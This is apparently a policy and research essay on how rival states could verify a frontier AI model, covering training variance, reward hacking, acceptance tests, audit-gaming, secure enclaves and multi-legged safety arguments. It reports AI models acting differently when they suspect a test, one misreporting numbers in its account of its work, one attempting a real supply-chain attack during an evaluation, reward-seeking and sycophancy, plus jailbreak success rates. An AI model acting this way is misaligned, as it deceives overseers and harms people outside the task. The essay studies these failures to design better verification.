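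The tasks were puzzles, and the largest model had 85 million weights, but the algorithm is standard for training language models. If a safety recipe relied on it to teach a behaviour that the model rarely showed beforehand, such as admitting to a mistake, the model might learn the behaviour in one fully attested run and not in another.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model of 2 billion weights 60 times, each time with the same starting weights and the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own reward. The trained models had quite different personalities. When asked what they were, they gave answers ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and the self-chosen reward probably exaggerates the differences, since no fixed standard pulls the runs back together.

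None of these experiments measures how much safety varies between full training runs of a leading model. It may vary less than in small models. If so, most models from a good recipe would pass, and the test would rarely delay anyone. But a verifier who skipped the test on that assumption would need evidence for it, and getting that evidence requires testing models from several runs.

### Faults that affect every run

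Some runs of a recipe turn out better than others by chance, but a defect in the recipe pushes all of them in the same direction, so running it again does not fix the problem. Fraser and colleagues found both effects. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every setup, whatever the seed, but the seed affected how much. The data seems to have been the main cause of the general rise, since Llama was much less harmful after fine-tuning on its own answers to the same questions than after fine-tuning on the human-written ones.

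Training can introduce such a defect without anybody intending it. Reinforcement learning can spread any trait that high-scoring answers tend to share. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, let z be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that does not, and let w be the factor by which a training update multiplies the answer's probability. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of w is 1, and the share of answers with the trait changes by

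Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and graders slightly prefer them. If an update multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.08 and of the others by 0.98, the flattering share rises to 0.2 × 1.08 = 21.6%. This rise of 1.6 percentage points equals the covariance between whether an answer flatters and its multiplier. Over thousands of updates, a small preference can produce a large change. In the simplest experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking*, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait linked to quality became more common and one linked to poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change.

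*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general way to measure these pressures, Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

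The tasks and the scoring rule are part of the recipe, so these pressures act on every run that follows it. Chance still affects how far they push each run, especially when a trait starts out rare and may or may not become established early. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores such "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning can matter a great deal. A recipe that fixes the reinforcement learning but not the starting model would therefore leave out part of what causes the model's behavior.

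Training data can carry a defect too. Reward hacking is earning a reward by cheating, for instance by editing the check instead of solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) showed that even a very small share of cheating demonstrations in fine-tuning could make models that would otherwise have resisted reward hacking prone to it in later reinforcement learning. The testbed covers only overt cheating on short coding tasks. If the two states overlooked a few such demonstrations in the agreed data, the developer would train on that data exactly as committed and obtain a clean attestation.

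A single training run is rarely enough to tell a defect in the recipe from bad luck. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs that o3, an OpenAI model, became more reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Differences between the two recipes may explain this, but the o3 versions all came from a single training run, so another run of either recipe might have given a different result.

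Researchers can do better by counting runs instead of test questions. An appendix to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment that follows from reward hacking, reduces each run to a single score because error bars based on test samples can understate the variation between runs. With only four or five runs per training method, the main comparisons still gave a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs, because the two groups' scores did not overlap. A difference that consistent is hard to attribute to chance. Failures in several separate runs would likewise suggest a problem with the recipe, while a failure in only one could be due to either the recipe or chance.

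### Narrowing the range, or testing only some runs

The two states could try to make the recipe more reliable instead of testing every model. This is worth doing because each failed run wastes a great deal of money. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles, none of the runs learned a particularly rare behaviour on the original training budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did. A recipe designer who knew which behaviours were rare could add training until nearly every run learned them.

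But somebody would have to test many models to find out whether the range had narrowed. Even if it had, every model could still fail the test if the recipe has a defect. And extra training for a known weakness may do nothing about a weakness that nobody has thought to look for.

Another option is to test a sample of runs, as a factory tests a few items from each batch. If n runs all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that the share of bad runs is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 20 passes, that limit is almost 14%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 passes, and hardly any state would train a leading model 59 times. A developer may use a recipe for only one or two such models before replacing it, which leaves no batch to sample from. Factories also sample because some tests destroy the product, but testing a model doesn't change its weights.

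### When results carry over to a sibling model

A verifier that has already tested one model can use those results when judging a sibling, meaning a model from a separate run of the same recipe. Chang and colleagues' data give some idea of how useful the earlier results are. The table compares siblings with twins, which share a pretraining run, and with models trained on different data.

| Measure from Chang and colleagues | Twins | Siblings | Different data |
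|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between failure rates on each prompt | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that breaks one model at least nine times in ten does the same to the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| How often the other model fails on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| The other model reverses a 10-to-20-point lead of one attack template over another | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

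Attacks carry over fairly well as a group. On the prompts that worked best against one model, a sibling failed only about 7% less often. Individual attacks carry over less reliably. The most effective of the 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of sibling pairs, compared with 67% of twin pairs, and about four in ten of the prompts that reliably broke one model did not reliably break its sibling. Twins disagreed on a quarter of such prompts, so some of that disagreement is noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. The verifier should therefore begin with the attacks that broke the earlier model, but a verifier who tried only those could miss weaknesses specific to the new one.

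When one model passes the test, that is weak evidence about another model trained with the same recipe. The pass suggests that the recipe can produce a passing model, but the new model may behave differently and may fail on prompts that the earlier model handled well.

Twins make a better but still limited case for reusing results. If the variance shares above also hold on the judge's scale, a new post-training seed alone moves the average failure rate by roughly 2 points, which could change whether a model near the pass line passes. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples and left out reinforcement learning, where Zhong's runs diverged widely from a single starting model. Small changes late in pretraining can also matter. Chang and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that branches of one pretraining run differing only in the last 1% of their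 data refused differently after identical post-training.

One model's test results carry over in full to another only when their weights are identical. This covers copies of a certified model and exact repeats of a deterministic training run, which would produce a model with the same fingerprint as the original.

Evidence of a defect in the recipe applies to more models than a pass does. If a verifier traces one model's failure to bad demonstrations in the agreed training data, it has reason to suspect every other model trained on them, including any already certified.

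## What a verifier's test of the finished model can show

Following the training recipe does not guarantee how a model will behave, so the verifier also runs an acceptance test on the exact weights the developer wants to deploy.

Developers already run similar checks on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests of how much the model could help with weapons, hacking and automating AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, separately examined the model's ability to automate AI research and reached similar conclusions. But Anthropic set the thresholds and decided what the results meant. If State A did the same for its own model, State B would be relying on State A's judgement, even if attestation confirmed that the scores were real.

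Monitoring covers real use after release. It can catch failures that no tester imagined, but only once they have happened. State B can also hardly expect to read the conversations of State A's citizens and ministries. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards in layers, from training through deployment to later monitoring, so that one layer may stop a failure that another missed. The acceptance test adds a layer just before deployment, when refusing the model is easier than recalling it later.

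### What the test can contain

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, whether or not it normally would. A model that designs a working cyberattack in a test has that ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with too little skill or time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists repeated sampling, longer reasoning and agent software (programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks) as ways to get more capability from a model without training it further. A capability result therefore means little unless the testers report the tools and computation they used.

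The biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, illustrate the results such tests produce. Teams worked on difficult scenarios with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. According to the system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found subtle but pervasive failures of judgement in the model's work.

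It isn't obvious whether those numbers count as a pass. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that outsiders couldn't tell what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic held the same judgement for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". A company can tolerate that uncertainty, but two rival states would probably interpret an ambiguous result in opposite ways.

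Refusal and misuse tests measure whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. Testers send it plain harmful requests, then attacks designed to get round its safeguards. For models released up to July 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. If each try were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce this result, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. A model that looks fairly safe in a one-attempt test could therefore do poorly in a ten-attempt test.

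Newer models may resist attacks better. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.1 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stronger filters against misuse. At release, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But how many weaknesses testers find depends on how many people look and for how long. Bengio and colleagues mention one study that invited the public to attack models and collected over 60,000 successful attacks.

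An alignment audit examines what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. Testers usually simulate the setting, such as an invented company with fake files and a forbidden shortcut to the goal, to keep an untested model from doing real damage. The model's actions may still reach outside the simulation. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people unconnected to the task.

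Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The investigators recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has reasoned that the setting is simulated. Two states would do well to write this into their agreement, since a developer whose model failed an audit would be tempted to argue that the model knew the setting was simulated.

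Testers can also inspect a model's internals. As a model works, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers can sometimes work out from these what the model is representing, including things that never appear in its answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's method for Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each test transcript. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly a given internal state is present and connected to the model's actions. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the state to a concrete choice.

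Inspecting a model's internals could reveal that an acceptable answer had a worrying cause. It is less useful for clearing a model, because a bad motive could take a form that the tools do not detect. It also requires the most access, since the testers' software has to run alongside the weights.

Of these four kinds of test, capability tests provide the strongest evidence against a model, because a demonstrated ability is hard to dispute. None of the four provides equally strong evidence in a model's favor.

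### Committing first, then drawing the questions

Any of these tests can mislead if the developer knows the questions while it can still change the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which a company uses cryptography to prove that its secret model meets a standard on a set of audit data. They showed that a company that knew the data in advance could produce a model that scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptographic proof was still correct, but it covered only the model's performance on the audit set.

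Most of these experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort records through a series of questions. Work on neural networks was preliminary, and the results give no reason to expect the same 70-point gap in a language model. But the gap did not depend on a flaw in the cryptography, so better cryptography would not close it. The company could also produce the gap without knowing the whole audit set, and common statistical tests for differences between the training data and the audit data regularly failed to detect any.

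Attestation would not have helped, because a company could train its model correctly on the data it had declared, prove it, and still pass the audit with a model that performs badly everywhere else. If the recipe were agreed, its rules on data would limit what a developer could do, but a developer that keeps its data secret behind a commitment would have more room.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers did not specify when the developer would see the audit data but suggested using public datasets, which a developer could study for as long as it wanted.

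Their remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data. The developer first commits to the model. The auditor then draws test items at random from the population of cases it cares about, and the developer proves how the committed model performs on them. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes a test run in this order very probably meets the standard across the whole population, within a margin that shrinks as the number of items grows.

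When the two states are rivals, the agreement must constrain the verifier too. If State B could write its questions after studying the model, it could choose ones the model was bound to fail, so it should commit to its whole pool of questions before it gets any access to the model. The two states can then draw questions from the pool together. Each commits to a secret random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which questions to use. Neither state can steer the draw, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The agreement would need to penalize a state that saw the other's number and then refused to reveal its own.

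Fixed questions do not suit every test. A person looking for jailbreaks changes approach based on the model's answers, and an alignment audit may need many turns. For these tests, the states can agree in advance on the testing software, the number of attempts, the time allowed and the scoring rule.

Test questions also become less useful once the developer has seen them. Luck and colleagues conclude that a scheme that reuses test data is unlikely to be secure if the developer learns much of that data during an audit. State B would therefore have to keep writing new questions, even for a sibling of a model it had already tested.

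A test covers only the range of situations from which its questions are drawn, even if the questions are fresh. If State B draws every question from a population of office tasks, a pass supports a claim about office tasks, but the model's behaviour in control of a power station remains unknown. For many ordinary products, the auditor can sample from past cases. A new and more capable model may meet situations that no earlier model faced, so State B has to guess what the population should contain.

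### Testing without exposing the weights or the questions

State A will not want to hand its weights to a rival. State B will want to keep its test questions secret, since leaked questions would spoil later tests and questions about weapons could reveal what its experts know. Scher and Thiergart suggested bringing the weights and questions together inside protected areas of a chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

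The protected area, or enclave, starts from a software image that both the developer and the auditor can inspect. Its chip signs a statement of what software has loaded, together with a new encryption key. After both sides check the statement, the developer uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted questions and scoring code. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test in isolation and releases a single overall score. It also publishes a signed record that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring code.

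The team tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. Their enclave could use only ordinary processors, which run language models slowly.

| Set-up in the prototype's experiments | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
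| GPU without enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Using the enclave multiplied the cost of the test by about 2.2, and using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU multiplied it by about 21.7, for a total increase of about 48-fold. Generating 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that an enclave on a GPU could reduce the total overhead to about fivefold, but they did not build one.

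A state could afford even a fivefold overhead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the models. At that price, generating a billion tokens for a test would cost $40,000, or $200,000 with the overhead, while the training run might cost perhaps $100 million or more.

Size and security are harder problems than cost. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into the enclave. When they wrote in 2025, a GPU enclave could not yet span several GPUs, and leading models need many. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. They could repeat the test on chips from several makers and each believe the result from a maker they trust, but then an attacker who broke any one of those chips could leak the weights or the questions. If the two sides are states capable of sophisticated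 physical attacks, the jointly guarded data centre that Baker and colleagues proposed for replaying training seems a better place to run the test too, with enclaves as a second barrier.

A single score also leaves out much of what a careful tester would want, although it suits a benchmark with automatic marking. In a biology trial, people have to work with the model for hours and read its answers, which reveals a good deal about the model. In an alignment audit, investigators may want to follow up a strange reply. The two states could agree on software to question the model and mark its answers inside the enclave, or they could let inspectors read selected transcripts on site. Seeing more would help State B judge the model, but it would also mean that State A reveals more.

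### Which model the certificate covers

The signed record identifies the weights that were tested, and Schnabl and colleagues' design also links them to the deployed model. That model runs in an enclave that will not start if the model's fingerprint differs from the recorded one, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

Commercial services do not yet work this way. Ansari surveyed four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) and found that none offered such proof through its public model interface, though Google and Amazon both sell enclaves in their cloud services. He attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology, and expects it could close in two to three years.

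That would help a regulator dealing with a cooperative company. Ansari rated none of his twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use as adequate against a capable state that wanted to run a different model and lie about it. This is one author's assessment, but it is consistent with the doubts about chips under a rival's physical control. State B would therefore need inspectors or sensors at the data centre as well as signed records.

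Changes after the test create a further difficulty, because some of them leave the fingerprint as it was.

| Change after the test | Does the fingerprint of the weights change? | What should happen to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or other further training | Yes | It lapses |
| Compression of the weights | Yes | It lapses for the compressed copy |
| New tools, memory or agent software | No | It lapses if they go beyond what the test covered |
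| More computation for each answer | No | It lapses above the tested limit |
| Weaker filters on requests or answers | No | It lapses for any result that relied on the filters |

Even brief, harmless-looking fine-tuning has to void the certificate. Bengio and colleagues describe models that developers fine-tuned to write insecure code and that then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They also report that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse "unlearning", a technique for removing harmful knowledge from a model.

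Compression is a milder case. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed Llama answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version, although some of that difference came from other settings. It gave toxic answers to 2.4% of 500 prompts, against 2.6% for the full version, a difference of one answer. Their protocol lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, so users can treat a test of one as an approximate test of the other. A rival state has less reason to accept the approximation, especially if the developer chooses the compression method. Testing the version that State A will run would be safer.

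A fingerprint of the weights does not identify the tools, computation limit or filters a model runs with. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a certificate for the weights alone would cover both, even though a misuse test could give quite different results for each. The certificate should therefore also identify the filters, the permitted tools and the limit on computation. A state that holds the weights can remove any filter, so State B would also want to test the model with the filters off.

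### Why a dangerous model can pass

An acceptance test samples a model's behaviour, so it can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 requests, a test with 10,000 representative requests will miss it about 90% of the time, since 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90. If the model handles 100 million requests a day, the failure will occur about a thousand times a day. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on situations where they expect trouble, but this doesn't help them find failures in situations they haven't thought of.

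A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. By Anthropic's measure, internal readings connected awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The comparable figures that cheema cites from the system card are 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an earlier figure of about 29% for transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. That figure is not comparable with the others, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion.

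A verifier cannot work out how to correct the results from the 43% figure alone. The scores are too good if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and too bad if it takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

Two studies from November tried to measure it, with different results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A verifier who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated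 how often it took the shortcut without the line by a factor of about five.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation was meant to measure shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

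The two findings may be compatible. peralice's added line told the models they were in a test, but it also mentioned agent behaviour, which nearly told them what the testers cared about. If the models' guess about the test's purpose is what matters, a verifier should worry less about revealing that a test is taking place and more about revealing its purpose. But one environment is limited evidence, and the models in the two studies came from different companies.

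Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because OpenAI has records of real use, and the company is starting to track the gap directly. State B would have no such records for a model that State A has not yet released. State B could instead run a scenario with and without clues about its purpose and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A large change would be reason to distrust the other scores too.

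Scoring can go wrong even without such clues. peralice at first thought the automatic grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's work by mistake, because the model's account of that work looked honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in that account differed from those in the code. Anyone scoring the account alone would have passed the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes. A test of behaviour therefore cannot rule out deliberate concealment.

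Training can make the problem worse by rewarding a model for satisfying whoever is grading it. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of growing reward-seeking in o3 that point to this danger. A model that has learned to seek reward could treat the verifier as another grader, doing what it thinks the verifier wants during the acceptance test and something else in ordinary use, where it expects nobody to score it.

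A well-known false pass happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after the problem became obvious in public use.

OpenAI had tested the model before release, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

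OpenAI had also changed the training, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User approval helped to shape the model and then counted in its favour when OpenAI decided whether to release it. The trial was a poor check on flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered would give high ratings both in training and in the trial. A rival state's verifier would have had no stake in the launch, but it would have caught the fault only if it had thought to test for flattery.

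## How the two kinds of evidence divide the work and add up

A verifier who knew that OpenAI was training GPT-4o partly on users' ratings could have guessed that the model might learn to please people and written a test for flattery.

Process evidence can help testers in this way and can also support some claims that no test could settle. Other claims depend almost entirely on tests. If two states don't work out in advance which evidence each claim needs, they may certify a claim that neither kind can show.

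### Which evidence supports which claim

The table rates six claims that two states might want a certificate to include. The ratings assume that the attestation and the test both work as intended.

| Claim | Process evidence | Outcome evidence | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used no forbidden data | Strong for exact passages. For broad categories, only as good as the classifier that looks for them | Weak. A model may have learned from data that it never reveals | Process |
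| The developer did not train on the test | Strong if the log covers the weights' whole history | Strong if the verifier draws fresh questions after the developer fixes the weights | Both |
| Nothing undeclared changed the model | Strong against large changes, weak against a few false steps | Weak. A small change can leave the average scores as they were | Process |
| The model has no dangerous capability | Weak. Leaving out dangerous data only lowers the odds | Moderate. A test can prove that a capability exists more easily than that it doesn't | Mainly outcome |
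| The model reliably refuses harmful requests | Weak. Safety training took place, but it may not have worked | Strong for the kinds of request tested, if there are enough of them | Mainly outcome |
| The model has no hidden aims | Weak. An aim can arise from the agreed training | Weak. A model may behave well because it suspects a test | Neither |

Tests can provide evidence that a developer trained on forbidden data, but they can't rule it out. If a model recites a banned document word for word, the verifier has good reason to think that the developer trained it on that document. But the developer may have done so even if the model can't recite it.

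Training on the test is a familiar problem for ordinary developers. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner said that an evaluation has to check whether an AI agent is cheating, for instance by hard-coding the outputs a test expects. Another found it hard to build a benchmark that the model had not already seen in training. Fresh questions stop a developer from training on them in advance, but the developer could still train heavily on questions of the same type, which might raise the score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. A verifier could check the attested training data for this.

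A recipe can make a dangerous capability less likely by leaving out, say, texts on how to grow dangerous viruses. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover an AI system's capabilities after training rather than engineering them line by line. A claim about capabilities therefore has to rest mostly on tests.

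A model has a hidden aim if it pursues a goal that it conceals from the people overseeing it. State A might try to plant one, such as loyalty to its own government. Attestation makes this harder, because State A would have to fit the necessary training into a handful of false steps or hide it in data that the recipe allows. But attestation does nothing about a hidden aim that emerges from the agreed training. The two states could more reasonably certify a narrower claim, such as that an audit of an agreed size found no sign of one.

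### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call a case that combines separate lines of evidence a multi-legged argument. They had used such arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence to place in the combination when Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) made a tentative start on one in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

Each leg consists of evidence and assumptions that together support a claim at some level of confidence. For example, engineers might claim that a nuclear reactor's protection software fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. Their evidence might be 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a run that good would happen only about 1% of the time (0.999^4,603 ≈ 0.01), so the engineers can be 99% confident in the claim, assuming the test demands were representative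 of real ones. An acceptance test of an AI model requires a similar assumption, and also that the model does not behave differently because it is being tested.

Let α be the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, and p the probability that they are false. If the engineers pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, their total doubt is at most

α(1 − p) + p

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the doubt is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, so one statistical leg gives 81% confidence. Further tests of the same kind would shrink α but leave p unchanged, so even endless testing could not raise the confidence above 90%.

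Now add a second statistical leg of equal strength that rests on different assumptions. Let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. The doubt is then at most

α(1 − r) + r

If the assumptions fail independently, r = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the confidence rises to 89.1%. The second leg removes nearly all the doubt about assumptions, so most of the remaining doubt is α. In this calculation, two sound legs support the claim no more strongly than one. The confidence would be 97.2% if two sound legs made the claim certain, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think that may be unrealistically optimistic.

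The gain depends on how often the assumptions fail together.

| Argument | Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | – | 81% |
| Two legs, independent assumptions | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two legs, partly shared weaknesses | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two legs, fully shared weaknesses | 10% | 81% |

If the two legs share all their weaknesses, the second leg's assumptions are false whenever the first leg's are, so the extra evidence adds nothing. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the legs to share some weaknesses in practice, because engineers who discovered that their tests were unrepresentative would probably wonder what else they had misunderstood about the system.

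Attestation and an acceptance test could share weaknesses. If the same experts write the recipe and the test, neither will cover a danger the experts overlooked. If the attestation and the test both run inside protected areas of the same make of chip, an attacker who breaks that protection can forge both. And if the model that graded answers during training also marks the test, it will repeat its mistakes. The two states could reduce the overlap by using separate teams, different hardware and a different grader, at some extra cost.

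A more recent method treats independence as a claim that needs its own support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, take two lines of evidence that give 95% and 90% confidence. If the lines are independent, their doubts multiply to 0.005 (0.05 × 0.10), and the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the engineers are only 90% sure that the lines are different enough, the combined confidence drops to about 89.5%. This is lower than the stronger line gave alone, because the method counts zero confidence for the case where the independence claim fails. The uncertainty is even greater with weaker evidence. Two lines at 49% each could justify anything from 49%, if they address the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones.

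Two states have to write down their assumptions before they can judge whether those assumptions overlap, and AI developers have little practice at this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 developers, and ten scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions that their assurance measures depend on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined an argument about cyber misuse in which every part had to hold, and conjectured that it would be very hard to reach high confidence even in the individual parts. It suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

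### Why an attested recipe is not a proof of safety

Bloomfield and Littlewood also reach a much higher figure, 98.1%, by pairing the statistical leg with a mathematical proof that the software contains no faults. The proof is valid if the formal specification correctly captures what the engineers wanted. The claim can then be false only if that assumption fails, and the doubt is at most

α(1 − p)p + p² = 0.009 + 0.01 = 0.019

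This number does not apply to a certificate, even when attestation involves a mathematical proof, because the proof establishes only that the developer followed the recipe. If the recipe produces an unsafe model 5% of the time, a perfect attestation still leaves a 5% chance that the model is unsafe.

A single failed test would refute a proof that the software has no faults, but not a proof that a training run followed every step, because such a run can still produce a model that fails its acceptance test.

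### When good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a more detailed model of an argument that combines testing with a proof. The model allows for mistakes in the specification and in judging whether each test result counts as a failure.

In one example, each kind of evidence alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, where the specification and the judge tended to be wrong together, the two kinds of evidence alone left doubts of 12% and 7.4%, and combining them reduced the doubt only to 6.2%.

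They also found cases where favourable evidence lowered confidence. In one example, an imaginary expert starts out 99.6% confident in a system, but this falls to 66.8% after the system gets through 17,921 tests without a recorded failure. A clean record can mean either that the system is very reliable or that the judge misses failures, and the probability the expert gives to the second explanation rises from 0.6% to 47%.

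Adding a second leg can similarly lower confidence. In another example, 10,006 clean tests alone raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and the proof alone raised it to 96.6%, but the two together raised it only to 96.7%. The imaginary expert had been almost sure that the software contained some fault, though perhaps one so rare that it hardly mattered. Checking the software against a correct specification should have exposed that fault, so when the check found none, the probability that the specification was wrong rose from 0.04% to 3.7%.

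Littlewood and Wright found these examples by numerical search, and real experts seem unlikely to hold some of the starting beliefs. They also assumed that a wrong specification would always let the software through, and they take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. Still, the reasoning about judges applies to AI tests, where automated grading is common and sometimes badly wrong. If every earlier model failed against some jailbreaks and a new one resists all 10,000 attempts, State B should check its grader and look for leaked questions before it signs off on the model.

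### A worked example

This example uses invented rates to show the effect of combining the two conditions, since nobody has measured the real ones for a leading model. Suppose that attested runs produce an unsafe model 5% of the time and unattested runs 30% of the time, and that the acceptance test passes 20% of unsafe models and 98% of safe ones.

| Out of 1,000 models | Attested | Unattested |
|---|---|---|
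| Unsafe models | 50 | 300 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 10 | 60 |
| Safe models that pass | 931 | 686 |
| Chance that a passing model is unsafe | 1.1% | 8.0% |

If u is the share of unsafe models before the test, f the share of unsafe models that pass and s the share of safe models that pass, Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | pass) = uf / (uf + (1 − u)s)

Among models that pass the test, the unsafe share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.931), or 1.1%, for attested runs and 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.686), or 8.0%, for unattested runs. With neither condition, 30% of the models would be unsafe. Attestation alone would reduce this to 5%, and the test alone to 8.0%. A pass divides the odds that a model is unsafe by about five whatever the odds were before, so a model that passes is still more likely to be unsafe if its run was unattested.

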